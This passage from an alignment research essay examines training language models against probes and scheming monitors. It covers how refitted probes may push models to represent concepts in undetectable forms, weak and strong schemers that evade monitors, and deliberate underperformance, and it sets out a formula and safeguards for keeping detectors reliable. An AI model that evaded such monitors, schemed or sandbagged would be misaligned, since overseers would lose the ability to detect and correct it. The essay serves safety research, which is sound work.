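Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models but thinks a different kind of system could use such signals safely. His example is compassion. People feel distress when they merely believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must be responding to beliefs, which are internal states.

If the brain worked like a language model with a probe in its loss, people would escape the distress by ceasing to believe that the friend was suffering. Byrnes thinks this mostly doesn't happen because the brain updates beliefs from prediction errors and, separately, desires from reward. In his account, the reward system can read beliefs but cannot directly rewrite them. A language model has no such separation, because the same weights hold whatever beliefs and desires it has.

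Byrnes later added a correction that narrows this defence. Suppose a system already has two plans for deceiving people, and only one triggers an alarm. The reward cannot create the plan that avoids the alarm, but will make it more common if the system happens to try it. He also concedes that human compassion is less robust than it looks, partly because people learn to avoid situations and thoughts that would trigger it.

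A commenter suggested copying the arrangement with gradient routing, which confines an update to chosen weights. Signals from a probe would then change only the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such weights, or how to create them without making the model less capable.

Filtering a dataset once is also open-loop and needs no special architecture, because the probe reads only the starting model. Byrnes's correction also applies, since the model can still copy harmful examples that the probe missed. The loop closes when the model writes its own training data, as in the earlier example of repeated filtering.

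### Does the damage spread?

Schoen's worry about having nothing left to check holds only if damaging one internal detector damages all of them. Nanda replied that model internals are a broad category. If linear probes stop working, non-linear probes may still work, as may probes for other concepts and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

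McGrath defends training on internals but is cautious about this. The most successful tools so far, such as sparse autoencoders, share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. If training moved a concept into a form that violated the assumption, they might all miss it. He has more hope for activation oracles because they can read a wider range of forms.

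Nanda's own fear is that if the developer keeps refitting the probe during training, the model may learn to represent the concept in a way that no such probe can detect. Shifting its activations would evade the probe only briefly, so this would be the only lasting way to evade it. He thinks refitting would probably make the training more effective but undermine many other tools.

One commenter objected that if a model has moved a concept once and a new probe has followed it, this may show that the model will move it again, but gives no particular reason to expect a move that probes cannot follow. Nanda answered that each refit adds optimisation pressure against the concept being readable at all, so the risk accumulates.

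The 2026 study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen supports his claim about effectiveness but not his claim about damage. Refitted probes improved behaviour far more than frozen ones, and new probes could still detect harmfulness afterwards almost as well as before. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodic retraining made little difference to how often their models became honest, so the gain from refitting may not hold in other settings.

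The evidence covers models with 7 to 14 billion weights and, in the harmfulness experiments, at most 50 steps. If the largest fall in AUC, 0.04, continued at the same rate, 500 steps would take the AUC from just under 0.9 to about 0.5, the level of chance. There is no evidence that the decline would be this steady, but 50 steps are too few to show whether it would continue or stop. A larger model may also have more ways to represent the same concept.

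None of this applies directly to a one-off filter, which involves no refitting and puts no penalty on activations. The filter can still make other detectors less useful by changing the training data. If a second probe tends to miss the same examples as the first, the filter removes the examples that both would catch and leaves those that both miss. The second probe then becomes less useful on the new model, even though nobody used it for selection and its accuracy on general texts hasn't changed.

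### A test or a guide

The case for saving a detector for the end rests on a comparison in Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. In the earlier example, 10% of training ideas produce aligned models, and a developer who discards every model that fails the test ends up with an aligned one half the time. MacDermott also assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test is very close in its weights to a misaligned one that passes. If the developer puts the test into the loss, training will probably shift a failing model to the nearby misaligned one that passes, and the chance of an aligned model stays at 10%.

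He compares this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence, and the first person to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by looks up the translation.

The advantage shrinks if aligned models are rare or the test is poor. MacDermott calculates that if 1% of models are aligned and they pass the test twice as often as the others, testing raises the chance of getting an aligned model only to 2%. A commenter added that training ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. If alignment is hard, perhaps none of them works, in which case discarding models achieves nothing.

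Nanda questions whether current interpretability tests are good enough to be worth protecting. In February 2026 he knew of no lie detector that he trusted. He also described Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety assessments as experimental, and said the assessments' conclusions did not depend on it. If a probe is already a poor test, making it less reliable does little harm.

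This leads Schoen and Nanda to disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Schoen expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide things. He thinks this puts the burden on the wrong side, and notes that Anthropic at first trained on chains of thought and OpenAI had to publish a paper to establish the danger. Nanda replied that independent researchers could easily test a new method for this problem. But he would also want critics to show either that the method had failed at its purpose or that the tool it broke was important. Importance is hard to show for a tool whose main use lies in the future, so his standard favours using the method now, even if that breaks the tool.

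Whether a probe is worth using as a filter depends on the alternatives. In Rosser and Lee's experiment, a language model judge removed more of the risky financial advice than a probe did, so filtering with the probe would have risked making it less useful as a monitor while giving a worse result. A probe is easier to justify when the harm doesn't show in the text or when a judge would cost too much.

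### When removing detectable schemers helps

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* turns part of this dispute into a formula. It sorts the models that training might produce into three groups:

- aligned models, with probability A
- weak schemers, which the monitor catches at least some of the time, with probability W
- strong schemers, which it never catches, with probability S

Training against the monitor eliminates the weak schemers, and their probability passes to the other two groups. How it divides depends on R, the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. If R is 1, training removes only the weak schemers. If R is above 1, the lesson generalises, and training also favours aligned models over strong schemers.

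After training, the ratio is R × A/S and the two remaining probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of a strong schemer is S / (S + R × A). This is no higher than S when S + R × A is at least 1, which gives the condition

R ≥ 1 + W/A

In the post's example, 60% of a developer's past training runs produced weak schemers, and the developer assumes that at most 10% produced strong ones. That leaves at least 30% aligned, so R must be at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3. Taking the figures as exactly 30%, 60% and 10%, the outcomes are:

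| | Aligned | Weak schemer | Strong schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training against the monitor | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| After, with R = 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| After, with R = 2 | 86% | 0% | 14% |
| After, with R = 3 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| After, with R = 5 | 94% | 0% | 6% |

With R at 2, strong schemers still become more likely, even though aligned models receive about 56 of the 60 points of freed probability. The R needed to prevent this rises with the number of alarms. If only 10% of the runs had produced weak schemers and 80% aligned models, an R of 1.125 would be enough.

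The condition counts only strong schemers, which makes sense if weak ones are manageable because the monitor catches them. If a developer counted all misaligned models, the total would fall from 70% to 25% even with R at 1. The post makes an exception of this kind for a developer about to hand over control to the model, because a weak schemer would then be catastrophic too.

One commenter observed that restarting training whenever the monitor finds scheming is close to the case where R is 1. MacDermott recommends much the same procedure. In his example, it makes an aligned model more likely but also raises the share of misaligned models that pass the test from 9% to 50%. His baseline is releasing an untested model, whereas the formula's baseline is keeping a schemer that the monitor can still catch.

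Another commenter objected that training against a monitor ruins it as a measuring instrument, and that companies would then have every incentive to declare success. The post's author replied that some faults, such as deliberate underperformance, are frequent and individually minor. Seeing the same fault again teaches the developer little, the author argued, and removing it makes the model more useful for safety research.

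If we apply the same arithmetic to examples instead of models, the case against filtering is weaker. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 examples, 95% were harmless, the probe caught 4.5% as harmful, and it missed another 0.5%. R would need to be about 1.05 to meet the condition, but the filter also removed 190 harmless examples, so R was about 0.98 and the condition fails. Even so, the share of undetected harmful examples rises only from 0.50% to 0.53%, and the filter removes all the detectable ones. The formula gives only the direction of the change, and the change is tiny when harmful examples are rare. This comparison assumes that the model's behaviour follows the proportions in its data, which emergent misalignment shows is not always true.

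### Safeguards

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that some detectors should be kept out of training. McGrath suggests dividing them by speed. Tools used in training must be fast, while a final test happens once and can be slow, so sparse autoencoders could guide training and activation oracles or automated investigators could check the result. For data filtering, the training and test detectors also need separate labels, because a second probe trained on the same labels as the first will probably make the same mistakes, even if it reads another layer.

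Keeping detectors apart helps only if their errors differ, which a developer should measure. Two detectors can share blind spots, or training against one can make both less accurate. One proposed test for the second problem is to train a model against one of several detection methods and measure how much worse the others become at catching the misbehaviour that remains. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests estimating R similarly, by training against some monitors and evaluating with others. A commenter doubted that enough unrelated monitors exist, and the author concedes that good results in one setting might not carry over to another.

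Shared blind spots matter more for a filter, and a developer can look for them before training anything. In the dataset with 500 harmful examples, the filter's probe missed 50. Suppose that a held-out probe also misses 50 of the 500:

| Harmful examples that both probes miss | What the held-out probe catches of the 50 left |
|---|---|
| 5, as expected if their errors are unrelated | 45 |
| 25 | 25 |
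| 50 | 0 |

Both probes catch 90% of the harmful examples in every row, so their individual accuracy would not reveal the difference. The check needs labelled data and covers only the kinds of harm the labellers recognised.

A developer can also use the flagged examples to look for examples the detector missed. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends having a language model describe detected misbehaviour in specific and general terms, then drawing principles from the descriptions and training on those principles, rather than only penalising what the detector found. A judge that reads the text could use similar descriptions of the flagged examples to search the dataset a second time.

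The remaining proposal is to keep an earlier version of the model that no interpretability signal has influenced. The developer runs safety tests on that version and trusts the newer one no further than the results justify. For risky work, the developer could run both side by side, so that faults that might be hidden in the newer model show up in the older one. The proposer doubts that companies would shut down both models if the older one misbehaved. The proposal also rules out further capability training afterwards, because it could strengthen undetected faults.

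Comparing a model trained on filtered data with the starting model is not enough, because the starting model was never trained on the dataset and so cannot show what the removed examples would have taught. The developer would need to fine-tune a second copy on the unfiltered data and keep it for testing, where the probe can still give the warnings that filtering would have suppressed. This doubles the training compute, which is practical for a LoRA adapter but much less so for a large preference run.
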